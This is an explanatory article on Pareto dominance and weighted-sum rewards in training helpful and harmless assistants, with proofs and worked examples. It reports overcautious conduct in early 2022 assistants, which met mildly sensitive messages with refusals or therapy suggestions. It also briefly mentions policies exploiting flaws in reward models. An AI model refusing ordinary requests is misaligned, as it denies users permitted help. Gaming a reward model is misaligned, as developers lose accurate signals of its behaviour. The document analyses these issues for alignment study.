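# Pareto dominance and weighted-sum rewards in training helpful and harmless assistants

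## What does it mean for one assistant to dominate another?

When options are scored on several criteria, one Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Developers of AI assistants, the chat systems built on large language models, want several things from an assistant, chiefly helpfulness (doing well what the user asks) and harmlessness (not producing toxic text or aiding harmful plans). But training pushes a model towards higher values of a single number, so developers have to merge the criteria at some point, often into a weighted sum. Where and how they do this determines whether they can end up with an assistant that another available one beats on every criterion.

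### Value vectors

A policy is the trained model seen as a rule: for each prompt $x$ it gives a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$. A criterion is one thing by which people or programs score responses. Write $r_i(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ on criterion $i$, where higher is always better. Now draw prompts from a fixed distribution $D$, let the policy answer them, and average the scores:

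$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r_i(x,y)\,]$$

The list of these averages, one per criterion, is the policy's value vector $V(\pi)$. With two criteria it is a point on a plane. Here are four invented assistants, scored from 0 to 100:

| Assistant | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 30 |
| Birch | 60 | 80 |
| Cedar | 50 | 60 |
| Elm | 60 | 50 |

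A policy $\pi$ is *dominated* if some available policy $\pi'$ has $V_i(\pi') \geq V_i(\pi)$ for every criterion and $V_i(\pi') > V_i(\pi)$ for at least one. It is *strictly dominated* if some available policy has $V_i(\pi') > V_i(\pi)$ for every criterion. Birch beats Cedar on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so Cedar is strictly dominated. Elm ties with Birch on helpfulness and loses on harmlessness, so it is dominated, but not strictly, because no assistant in the table beats it on both.

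A policy is *admissible*, also called Pareto optimal or Pareto efficient, if no available alternative dominates it. Ash and Birch are admissible. A policy is *weakly admissible* if no available alternative strictly dominates it. Elm meets this weaker condition but is not admissible. The difference matters in practice because ties occur, for instance when a score has a ceiling and several assistants reach it. The value vectors of all available policies form the *attainable set*, and those of the admissible policies form the *Pareto front*. On a plot with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, the front is the upper right-hand edge of the attainable set.

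Dominance does not rank Ash against Birch. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that value vectors give only a partial ordering, so choosing among unranked policies requires further information about priorities. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same definition of dominance and recommends working with the whole Pareto front rather than a single summary number where trade-offs involving safety or fairness should stay visible.

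Pareto dominance is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, whose 1896 work is usually cited for it. Economists apply it to people instead of criteria. An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Statisticians arrived at the same definition through the decision theory that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. In that theory, a decision rule turns observations into actions, and its expected loss depends on a state of nature that the statistician does not know. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. The states of nature correspond to helpfulness and harmlessness for an assistant, and Wald's complete class theorem relates admissible rules to weighted averages of expected loss over those states. A dominated rule can still seem reasonable. For example, the James–Stein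 estimator dominates least squares, a textbook method, when a statistician estimates three or more means together and judges the estimates by their total squared error.

### Training on human comparisons

Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so developers estimate one from human choices. The procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, usually a language model with a single numerical output, to these choices. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a score $r$ and that people choose response $a$ over response $b$ with probability

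$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The probability that people choose $a$ depends only on the difference between the scores. They choose $a$ half the time when the scores are equal, about 73% of the time when $a$ scores 1 higher, and about 88% when it scores 2 higher. Fitting the reward model makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$.

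In the last stage, policy optimisation, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts probability towards the kinds of response that scored well. Reward models are reliable only near the sort of text they saw in training. Developers therefore usually subtract a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the reference model $\pi_0$ from which training started:

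$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the price.

### The assistant of 2022

The best-known attempt to train for both criteria in this way comes from the AI company Anthropic. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response, so the other counted as better. The workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless"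 meant. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds, in which better models wrote the responses, added 74,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons.

The team then trained one reward model on the mixture and one policy on that reward model. The KL penalty had little effect. With $\beta = 0.001$ and a divergence typically below 100, it was typically less than 0.1 points of reward, and a lead of 0.1 points raises a response's predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5%.

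The two criteria conflict. Bai and colleagues trained further reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with the total held at 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other kind, which means they tended to rank its pairs backwards.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, put figures on this reversal. They used the same data, which Anthropic had released as HH-RLHF and which in October 2026 still drew over 28,000 downloads a month, and trained 54 reward models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. One of their tests was XSTest, which contains dangerous prompts that an assistant should refuse and harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. The figures are the percentage of response pairs that the reward models ordered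 correctly, where guessing would give 50%:

| Training comparisons | Should refuse | Should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5 | 91.4 |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7 | 5.8 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 |

On these two measures no row dominates another. Mixing buys a large gain on one side at a smaller loss on the other.

Part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness seems to be a weakness of small models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Tanwar and Atanasova found a similar pattern on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, where the mixed reward model trailed the specialised ones by about six points at 135 million parameters and about one point at 1.7 billion.

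Much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness lies in the responses themselves. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), separate reward models for the two qualities scored the same HH-RLHF responses, written by a model that had not been optimised for either. The reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order only 26.0% of the time. In those pairs, one response dominates the other because it scores higher on both qualities, while in the remaining pairs, roughly three-quarters of the total, neither response dominates.

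The tension also appeared in the policies. Early in the project, many of them met any remotely sensitive message with the same exaggerated caution, recommending therapy to users who had expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A flat "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and is enough for a high harmlessness score. Because workers had picked out the worst responses, the data also held few examples of a *good* reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it. The team partly remedied this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during policy optimisation.

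In the final comparisons, crowdworkers judging only helpfulness preferred assistants trained purely for it, but those assistants were far easier to provoke into harm than the ones trained for both. Neither kind dominates the other, but a third assistant could still dominate either of them, so neither is necessarily admissible. The team attributed part of the gap to how it had collected the data, which suggests that better comparison data might have produced an assistant both more helpful and more harmless than the one trained for both.

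### Where the criteria become one number

The 2022 procedure merges the criteria in the data. Developers pool comparisons that people made under different criteria, and the reward model receives the winner of each pair without the question the worker was answering. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context and give HH-RLHF as an example. Nobody has to choose a weight, because the number of comparisons of each kind and the pairs they cover determine it. The same thing happens when annotators disagree and their judgements go into one training set. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) explicitly compares criteria to annotators and dominance to unanimity.

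Alternatively, developers can keep the comparisons apart, fit one reward model per criterion (as in Safe RLHF, which has one for helpfulness and one for harm) and add up the scores afterwards:

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_i w_i \, r_i(x,y)$$

A weighted sum of scores with fixed positive weights that sum to 1 is called *linear scalarisation*. A policy's average combined reward equals $\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi)$, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Weighting the scores of single responses therefore gives the same result as weighting the value vector. With equal weights, Birch scores 70, Ash 60, and Cedar and Elm 55 each. Ash scores higher than Birch when the weight on helpfulness exceeds 0.625.

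*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) aims to improve every criterion at once instead of combining them into a weighted sum, but its method still uses a weighted total to choose the winning and losing responses for training.

An *aggregation rule* is any function that turns several criterion scores into one score or one choice. It can treat different prompts and responses differently. For example, a developer could count only harmlessness on dangerous prompts and mostly helpfulness on the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards help and penalises unsafe responses in proportion to their severity. OpenAI reported gains in helpfulness and in safety on dual-use prompts (those that could serve good or bad ends), both in controlled experiments and in a comparison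 of GPT-5 with the earlier o3. If those measurements are right, the models trained with safe-completion dominated the older refusal-trained models on these measures.

Such rules can also arise without anyone writing them down. Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models, trained on pooled comparisons, were in effect first classifying the kind of prompt and then scoring the response accordingly.

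### Dominated relative to what?

Whether an assistant is dominated depends on the criteria, the available policies and the distribution of prompts. Changing any of these can create or remove dominance.

If we add honesty as a criterion and Cedar scores best on it, Cedar becomes admissible. How a criterion is measured matters as much as its name. In one experiment in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), "helpfulness" is the response's word count divided by 120, capped at 1, and "harmlessness" comes from a classifier of toxic language. The harmlessness score was 0.999 before training began, because the classifier detects rude wording, not dangerous assistance. On those two scores, a courteous 120-word guide to poisoning someone could dominate a short, sensible refusal.

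Whether a policy is admissible depends on which other policies are available. If Birch is removed, both Cedar and Elm become admissible, so a developer who cannot train Birch has no dominance-based reason to reject either. Adding policies can make others inadmissible. If the developer can randomly send half of all conversations to Ash and half to Birch, the resulting policy averages 75 on helpfulness and 55 on harmlessness. It beats Elm on both, so Elm is no longer even weakly admissible.

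Whether one assistant dominates another can depend on the mix of prompts, because a value vector is an average over them. Roijers and colleagues make the corresponding point about sequential decisions with several criteria, where the distribution of starting situations can affect whether a policy is worth keeping as a candidate. Suppose the table above rests on equal shares of ordinary and hazardous prompts. On the ordinary prompts, Birch scores 90 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, while Elm scores 50 for both. On the hazardous prompts, Birch scores 30 for helpfulness and 70 for harmlessness, while Elm scores 70 and 50. These scores average to the values in the table, where Birch dominates Elm. If 70% of the prompts are hazardous, however, Birch's helpfulness falls to 48 and Elm's rises to 64. Birch still leads on harmlessness, 76 to 50, so neither dominates.

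An average can also hide what happens on particular prompts. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) holds a task fixed and varies the apparent intent behind the request from benign to malicious. Some models that looked safe overall behaved inconsistently across the matched versions, and some reversed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase. Two assistants can have identical value vectors and still differ in how consistently they behave.

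## Can the policy that maximises a weighted sum be dominated?

A policy that maximises a weighted sum cannot be dominated if every weight is positive and the policy attains the maximum exactly. Any policy that dominated it would have a larger weighted sum, so the first policy would not be the maximiser. Training often fails to meet the two conditions.

### The proof

Let $\Pi$ be the set of available policies and write the weighted sum as

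$$S(\pi) = \sum_i w_i V_i(\pi)$$

Suppose that $\pi^*$ maximises it, so that $S(\pi^*) \geq S(\pi)$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$.

Take positive weights first, and suppose that some available $\pi'$ dominates $\pi^*$. Then $V_i(\pi') - V_i(\pi^*)$ is at least zero for every criterion and above zero for at least one. Multiplying these differences by positive weights and adding them up gives

$$S(\pi') - S(\pi^*) = \sum_i w_i\,[V_i(\pi') - V_i(\pi^*)] > 0$$

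This contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ has the largest sum. No such $\pi'$ exists, and $\pi^*$ is admissible.

If some but not all of the weights are zero, the argument no longer rules out a rival that is better only on a criterion with zero weight, because that advantage adds nothing to the sum. It still rules out a rival that is better on every criterion, since at least one of those advantages has a positive weight. So $\pi^*$ is weakly admissible.

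In the table of four assistants, Birch therefore outscores Cedar and Elm under any positive weights, so neither can maximise the weighted sum. Which admissible policy wins depends on the weights, and developers may not like the one they get. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, warn that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not get what they intended from weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

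*An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits the result to a 1968 paper by Geoffrion and a 1999 textbook by Miettinen. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) shows that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the maximiser unchanged. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so making the weights sum to 1 is just a convenience. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, use the same proof by contradiction for any function that strictly improves whenever one criterion improves and none gets worse.

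### The shape of the attainable set

The proof compares two value vectors and does not use the points between them, so the attainable set need not be convex (a set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points). It can be four separate points, or a region with dents and holes. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states the theorem without convexity and assumes convexity only for the converse, that every weakly admissible option maximises the sum for some weights.

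Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) confirm this in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. Every policy that maximises the sum under positive weights is still admissible, even though the attainable set of deterministic policies is generally not convex. However, some admissible policies may not maximise the sum under any weights.

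The proof assumes that a maximiser exists, which is always true when there are finitely many policies. But the usual output layer of a language model gives every possible response a positive probability, so the model can approach the policy that always gives the best response without reaching it. If the only two responses score (1,1) and (0,0), every policy that gives both a positive probability is strictly dominated by another that gives the better response slightly more often. *Approximate Solutions in Linear Fractional Vector Optimization* (Huong, 2024) describes a problem with two objectives to minimise, one of which can fall without limit, where not even a weakly admissible option exists. In cases like these, only an approximate guarantee is available.

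### Zero and negative weights

Qiu and colleagues give an example with five actions and two rewards. One action scores (0.8, 0.2), another scores (0.8, 0.7), and the other three score lower on the first reward. If all the weight is on the first reward, the first two actions tie at 0.8, and the optimiser may return (0.8, 0.2) even though (0.8, 0.7) dominates it. Moving 1% of the weight to the second reward breaks the tie, because the dominating action then scores 0.799 and the dominated one scores 0.794.

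If only one policy maximises the weighted sum, no other policy dominates it, even when some weights are zero. A policy that dominated it would have at least as large a sum, so it would be a maximiser too. Ties are likely when a score is capped, as in the word-count measure of helpfulness. An assistant trained on that score alone could insult its users and still tie with a polite one, because both get the same score once their responses are long enough to reach the cap.

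A negative weight is worse, because it can select a strictly dominated policy. Suppose only Birch (60, 80) and Cedar (50, 60) are available, and the weights are 1 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness. Birch scores −20 and Cedar −10, so Cedar is selected despite being worse on both criteria. The proof fails because multiplying Birch's advantage in harmlessness by −1 turns it into a loss.

A reward model can behave as though it had a negative weight on a quality its developers want, though no developer would set one deliberately. Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward models behaved this way on harmlessness pairs.

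### Five conditions

For positive weights, the guarantee of admissibility rests on five conditions:

1. The scores measure the criteria that the developer cares about.
2. The rival belongs to the set of policies over which the training maximised.
3. The comparison uses the same distribution of prompts as the training.
4. The weights are the same for every prompt and response.
5. The policy attains the maximum exactly.

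The theorem applies to the reward models' scores. If a reward model gives high helpfulness scores to confident nonsense, the policy that maximises the weighted sum is not dominated on those scores, but it may well be dominated on actual helpfulness and harmlessness.

Policies that dominate the chosen one are common outside the set over which the sum was maximised. A developer who maximises the sum perfectly with a 13-million-parameter model has no guarantee that the result won't be dominated by a 52-billion-parameter model, or by one trained from a better starting point. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes a subtler case, in which a single model receives the desired weights in its prompt and must work for all of them. Such a model can represent fewer policies than many separately trained models can, so a policy that is undominated in the smaller set could still be dominated by one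 in the larger. In the experiments, the two approaches produced comparable Pareto fronts.

Random mixtures of available policies, however, cannot dominate a policy that maximises the sum with positive weights, even though alternating between Ash and Birch beat Elm on both criteria. A mixture's weighted sum is the average of its components' sums, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

A policy that maximises the weighted sum on one mix of prompts can be dominated on another. Suppose Fir and Hazel are the only two assistants available. On ordinary prompts, Fir scores 90 on both criteria and Hazel scores 50. On hazardous prompts, Fir scores 30 on both and Hazel scores 40. With equal shares of each kind of prompt, Fir averages 60 on both criteria and Hazel averages 45, so Fir has the higher weighted sum under any positive weights. When 90% of the prompts are hazardous, Hazel averages 41 on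 both and Fir averages 36, so Fir is strictly dominated.

This reversal would not happen if the developer could build an assistant that answered ordinary prompts like Fir and hazardous ones like Hazel. That assistant would have the larger weighted sum for any mix of prompts. More generally, when fixed weights combine the criteria into a single reward, a policy that is best on each prompt is best for any distribution of those prompts. Roijers and colleagues similarly note that in decision problems with one reward, a policy that is optimal from every starting situation is optimal however often each situation occurs. The danger is therefore greatest when a model with limited capacity has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others, or when users send prompts that the training left out.

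The weights have to be the same for every prompt because a value vector averages each criterion over all prompts before any weight applies. If the weights vary between prompts, the training objective is no longer a weighted sum of those averages.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that developers generally cannot reach the exact optimum when they fine-tune a language model. How much of the guarantee still holds then depends on how far the policy falls short of that optimum.

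### Policies that fall slightly short

Let the weights be non-negative and sum to 1, and suppose that the policy $\pi$ falls short of the largest attainable sum by at most $e$. Then no available rival beats $\pi$ by more than $e$ on every criterion. To see why, suppose that some $\pi'$ did, so that $V_i(\pi') > V_i(\pi) + e$ for every $i$. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives

$$S(\pi') > S(\pi) + e$$

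But $S(\pi) + e$ is at least the largest attainable sum, so no available policy can have a larger sum. The argument also works when no maximiser exists, provided the sums have an upper bound from which to measure the shortfall.

Suppose a developer using equal weights ends up with an assistant that scores 59 on helpfulness and 77 on harmlessness. Its weighted sum is 68, 2 points below Birch's 70. Birch strictly dominates it, leading by 1 point on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness, so an assistant with a slightly lower sum can still be strictly dominated. With a 2-point shortfall, however, the smaller of the two leads cannot be more than 2 points.

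If a policy's weighted sum is $e$ below the maximum, a rival that is at least as good on every criterion can lead it by up to $e/w_i$ on criterion $i$, because a lead that large adds $e$ to the weighted sum. For example, if harmlessness has a weight of 0.05 and the assistant's weighted sum is 1 point below the maximum, a rival could match the assistant on helpfulness and beat it by 20 points on harmlessness. Positive weights therefore protect only weakly against dominance when one of them is tiny and the optimisation is imperfect.

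Qiu and colleagues analyse the Pareto suboptimality gap, which is roughly the smallest amount that must be added to a policy's score on every criterion so that no admissible policy beats it on all of them. The gap is zero exactly when the policy is weakly admissible. If a policy comes within $e$ of the maximum for some weighted sum, its gap is at most $e$. The reverse does not hold in general, but Huong proves it for linear problems. In these problems, if no other option beats a given option by more than $e$ on every criterion, that option comes within $e$ of the maximum for some choice of weights.

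The guarantee also has a ratio version for positive scores. In *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues (2019) count a solution as approximate if multiplying its score by some factor, say 1.05, makes it at least equal to any rival's. If this holds for the weighted sum, then against each rival it must also hold for at least one criterion, because a rival more than 5% ahead on every criterion would also be more than 5% ahead on the weighted sum.

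In practice, nobody knows $e$, because nobody knows the maximum. Kim and colleagues measure against the best performance that the available fine-tuning procedure can achieve. If $e$ is the distance to that benchmark, the guarantee covers only rivals that do no better than the benchmark on the weighted sum. *Which Preferences to Train On?* compares its single model with models trained separately for each set of weights, and notes that the largest gap it finds is only a lower bound on the true shortfall.

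### The effect of the KL penalty

If the objective includes a KL penalty, even a policy that maximises it perfectly does not reach the largest weighted sum. This objective, $J(\pi)$, is the average weighted reward $r_w$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the reference model $\pi_0$.

If any probability distribution over responses is available for each prompt, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r_w(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r_w(x,y)/\beta}$$

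Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives this closed form for a single reward. The proof in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) rewrites the objective for one prompt as

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

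Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the last term and cancelling gives back the original objective. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Now take one prompt with two responses. The good one scores 1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the bad one scores 0 on both, and the reference model picks each half the time. With equal weights, $r_w$ is 1 for the good response and 0 for the bad one. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum gives the good response with probability

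$$\frac{0.5\,e}{0.5\,e + 0.5} = \frac{e}{e+1} \approx 0.731$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, not the shortfall. The value vector is (0.731, 0.731). A policy that always gives the good response has the value vector (1, 1), so the penalised optimum is strictly dominated, although the weights are positive, the scores are right and the optimisation is exact.

The theorem has not failed, because the training maximised something other than the weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. Its objective has a third term, which rewards closeness to the reference model:

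| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | KL from reference | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Penalised optimum | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Always the good response | 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

If closeness, measured as minus the KL divergence, counts as a criterion with weight $\beta$, the penalised objective is a weighted sum with positive weights. The theorem then applies, so no available policy dominates the optimum on all three criteria. Always giving the good response scores higher than the optimum on helpfulness and harmlessness but lower on closeness, because its divergence is 0.693 and the optimum's is 0.111. The theorem covers closeness even though, unlike helpfulness and harmlessness, it is not an average of scores given to single responses, because the proof doesn't rely on that property.

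This also limits how much the penalty can reduce the weighted reward. No other policy has a higher penalised objective, so another policy's weighted reward can exceed this one's by at most $\beta$ times its extra divergence. In the example, the difference is 0.269 and the limit is 0.582. In Anthropic's 2022 training, the penalty was so small that it alone could hardly have produced an assistant dominated by a wide margin.

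A smaller $\beta$ brings the optimum closer to the unpenalised maximum. In the example, the probability of the good response rises to 0.881 at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 0.982 at $\beta = 0.25$. The penalty does not always lead to dominance. If the two responses scored (1, 0) and (0, 1), equal weights would give both a reward of 0.5, and the optimum would be the reference model. Its value vector of (0.5, 0.5) is admissible even if closeness to the reference model is not counted as a criterion, because any gain on one criterion comes with an equal loss on the other.

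Researchers sometimes treat closeness to the reference model as a criterion. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) varies $\beta$ to plot a Pareto front of reward against divergence, and reports that its method, which penalises distance from a blend of the starting and current policies, achieved higher reward at lower divergence on three datasets. But users do not benefit from closeness itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists the reasons for the penalty, which include keeping responses varied and stopping the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. In the two-response example the scores have no flaws to exploit, so unless variety is worth something in itself, the penalty lowers the score on each criterion by 0.269 without any benefit. With a learned reward model, the policy that appears to dominate may score higher because of errors in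 the reward model, and in that case staying close to the reference model can be worth the lower scores.

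## Which undominated policies can a weighted sum reach?

If policies can choose between responses at random, every undominated policy maximises a weighted sum for some weights. Excluding dominated policies does not by itself guarantee that every undominated policy can be reached. For example, a training method that always produced Ash would never return a dominated assistant, but it would also never produce Birch, which is undominated too.

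A common objection in alignment papers is that weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, write that linear scalarisation "cannot recover policies in non-convex regions of the Pareto frontier". A non-convex region is a dent, where the front falls below the straight line between two attainable value vectors. The claim is correct about dents because, for any positive weights, a point below the line has a smaller weighted sum than some point on the line, and therefore than at least one end of the line. But the objection only matters if a language model's attainable set has dents, which depends on which policies are available.

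### A partial answer that no weights select

Suppose that an assistant can respond to a borderline request in three ways, and that $w$ is the weight on helpfulness:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 | $w$ |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ |
| Partial answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the partial answer. But if the assistant must always give the same response, the partial answer is undominated, because it is less harmful than the full answer and more helpful than the refusal. In that case, the weighted sum misses an undominated policy.

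If the assistant can also give the full answer half the time and refuse the other half, that policy averages 0.5 on both criteria and dominates the partial answer. The weighted sum still never selects the partial answer, but this no longer rules out an undominated policy.

Suppose instead that the partial answer scores 0.6 on both criteria. Its weighted sum is then 0.6 for any weights, which is the maximum when neither $w$ nor $1-w$ exceeds 0.6. Any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore selects it, with ties at the two ends. No mixture of full answers and refusals can dominate it, because the mixture's two scores add up to 1 and the partial answer's add up to 1.2.

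### Why randomising removes the dents

The same thing happens with any two policies. Take $\pi$ and $\pi'$, and let a third policy follow $\pi$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi'$ otherwise:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi'(y \mid x)$$

Each criterion's value is an average over responses, so it changes in proportion to their probabilities, and

$$V(\pi_\lambda) = \lambda V(\pi) + (1-\lambda) V(\pi')$$

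As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the mixture's value vector moves along the straight line between the value vectors of the two original policies. If all such mixtures are available, the attainable set is convex, even if the criteria conflict sharply or the reward functions are irregular. In a conversation with several turns, the developer can choose randomly between the two policies once, at the start.

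Language models usually choose responses at random anyway, because the software normally samples each token (a piece of text) from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Qiu and colleagues prove that with finitely many situations and actions, the attainable set of randomised policies is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. With a fixed vocabulary and a length limit, there are only finitely many possible responses. The result therefore also covers an idealised language model that can give those responses any probabilities, provided the number of prompts is finite.

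### From a point on the front to its weights

If the attainable set is convex, then for any weakly admissible policy there are weights under which it maximizes the weighted sum. The proof uses a supporting hyperplane, which with two criteria is a straight line that touches the attainable set without cutting through it.

Let $A$ be the attainable set and $v^*$ the value vector of a weakly admissible policy. Let $Q$ contain every vector that is larger than $v^*$ on every criterion, whether or not any policy attains it. $A$ and $Q$ have no point in common, because a common point would belong to an available policy that strictly dominates the chosen one. Both sets are convex, so the separating hyperplane theorem provides weights $w$, not all zero, and a number $c$ such that

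$$w \cdot v \leq c \;\text{ for all } v \in A, \qquad w \cdot u \geq c \;\text{ for all } u \in Q$$

None of the weights can be negative. If $w_i$ were negative, we could increase $u_i$ without limit while staying inside $Q$, and $w \cdot u$ would eventually fall below $c$. Since $v^*$ belongs to $A$, we have $w \cdot v^* \leq c$. Since $Q$ contains points as close to $v^*$ as we like, we also have $w \cdot v^* \geq c$. So $w \cdot v^* = c$, which is the largest weighted sum that any available policy attains.

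Wald's complete class theorem is the statistical version of this result. The weights become a prior, which gives a probability to each state of nature. A Bayes rule is a decision rule that minimises the average expected loss under some prior. If there are finitely many states and the set of attainable loss vectors is closed and bounded, each rule that is not a Bayes rule is dominated by one that is, so every admissible (undominated) rule is a Bayes rule. With infinitely many states, limits of Bayes rules may also be needed.

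The weights can also be read as a prior over which objective is the true one. Roijers and colleagues describe a 1980 method by White and Kim that treats a problem with several objectives as if only one of them were the true objective and the agent did not know which. A weight of 0.7 on helpfulness then corresponds to a 70% chance that only helpfulness will count.

The hyperplane argument sometimes gives a criterion zero weight. Suppose the attainable set is a quarter-disc, the set of all pairs of non-negative scores whose squares add up to at most 1. The value vector (1, 0) is admissible because every other point scores lower on helpfulness. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 select roughly (0.994, 0.110), and weights of 0.99 and 0.01 select roughly (1.000, 0.010). The selected points approach (1, 0) but reach it only when harmlessness has zero weight. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell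 proved in 1953 that every admissible point in a closed, bounded and convex set is either the maximiser for some strictly positive weights or a limit of such maximisers.

In a polytope, weighted sums with strictly positive weights reach every admissible point without taking limits. Qiu and colleagues prove that when policies can randomise, a policy is admissible exactly when it maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights. If some weights may be zero, the maximisers are exactly the weakly admissible policies. When only deterministic policies are available, the maximisers may leave out some admissible policies. For problems that measure long-run average cost, Luo and Pappas likewise show that each admissible corner of the polytope is optimal for some strictly positive weights.

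The objection about dents in the Pareto front therefore fails for a model that can represent every distribution over responses. Bao and colleagues also object that a weighted sum allows a large gain in helpfulness to offset a severe safety violation, and they recommend hard constraints for such cases. If the constraint is a minimum *average* harmlessness score, the most helpful policy that meets it is weakly admissible, so some weights also select it, though other policies may tie with it. A ban on particular responses is different, because the average can be acceptable even when a few responses are terrible.

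### Deterministic policies

Some developers run their models deterministically, for example by always taking the most probable next token. The attainable set can then have dents, as it did when the assistant had to give the same response to the borderline request every time.

But a deterministic policy can still vary its behaviour over time or across prompts. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982) in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) dominates always choosing (1, 1), as long as each step counts for more than half as much as the one before. Similarly, if an assistant receives two equally common requests that both allow the three responses in the table, answering one fully and refusing the other averages 0.5 on both criteria, which dominates giving two partial answers.

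When traffic is spread over many prompts, deterministic policies come very close to every point on the front. All points on a straight stretch of the two-criterion front tie under some choice of weights. Starting from the policy at the most harmless end, we can switch one prompt at a time to the most helpful of the responses that tie for the best weighted score. Each switch moves the value vector along the stretch and, if scores run from 0 to 1, changes neither score by more than that prompt's share of the traffic. If no prompt accounts for more than 0.1% of the traffic, some deterministic policy is therefore within 0.001 of any chosen point on the front on each criterion. Any deterministic policy more than 0.001 below the front on both criteria is then strictly dominated by another deterministic policy. Luo and Pappas prove a related result for sequential problems, in which policies at neighbouring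 corners differ in just one state and the points between them require randomising only in that state.

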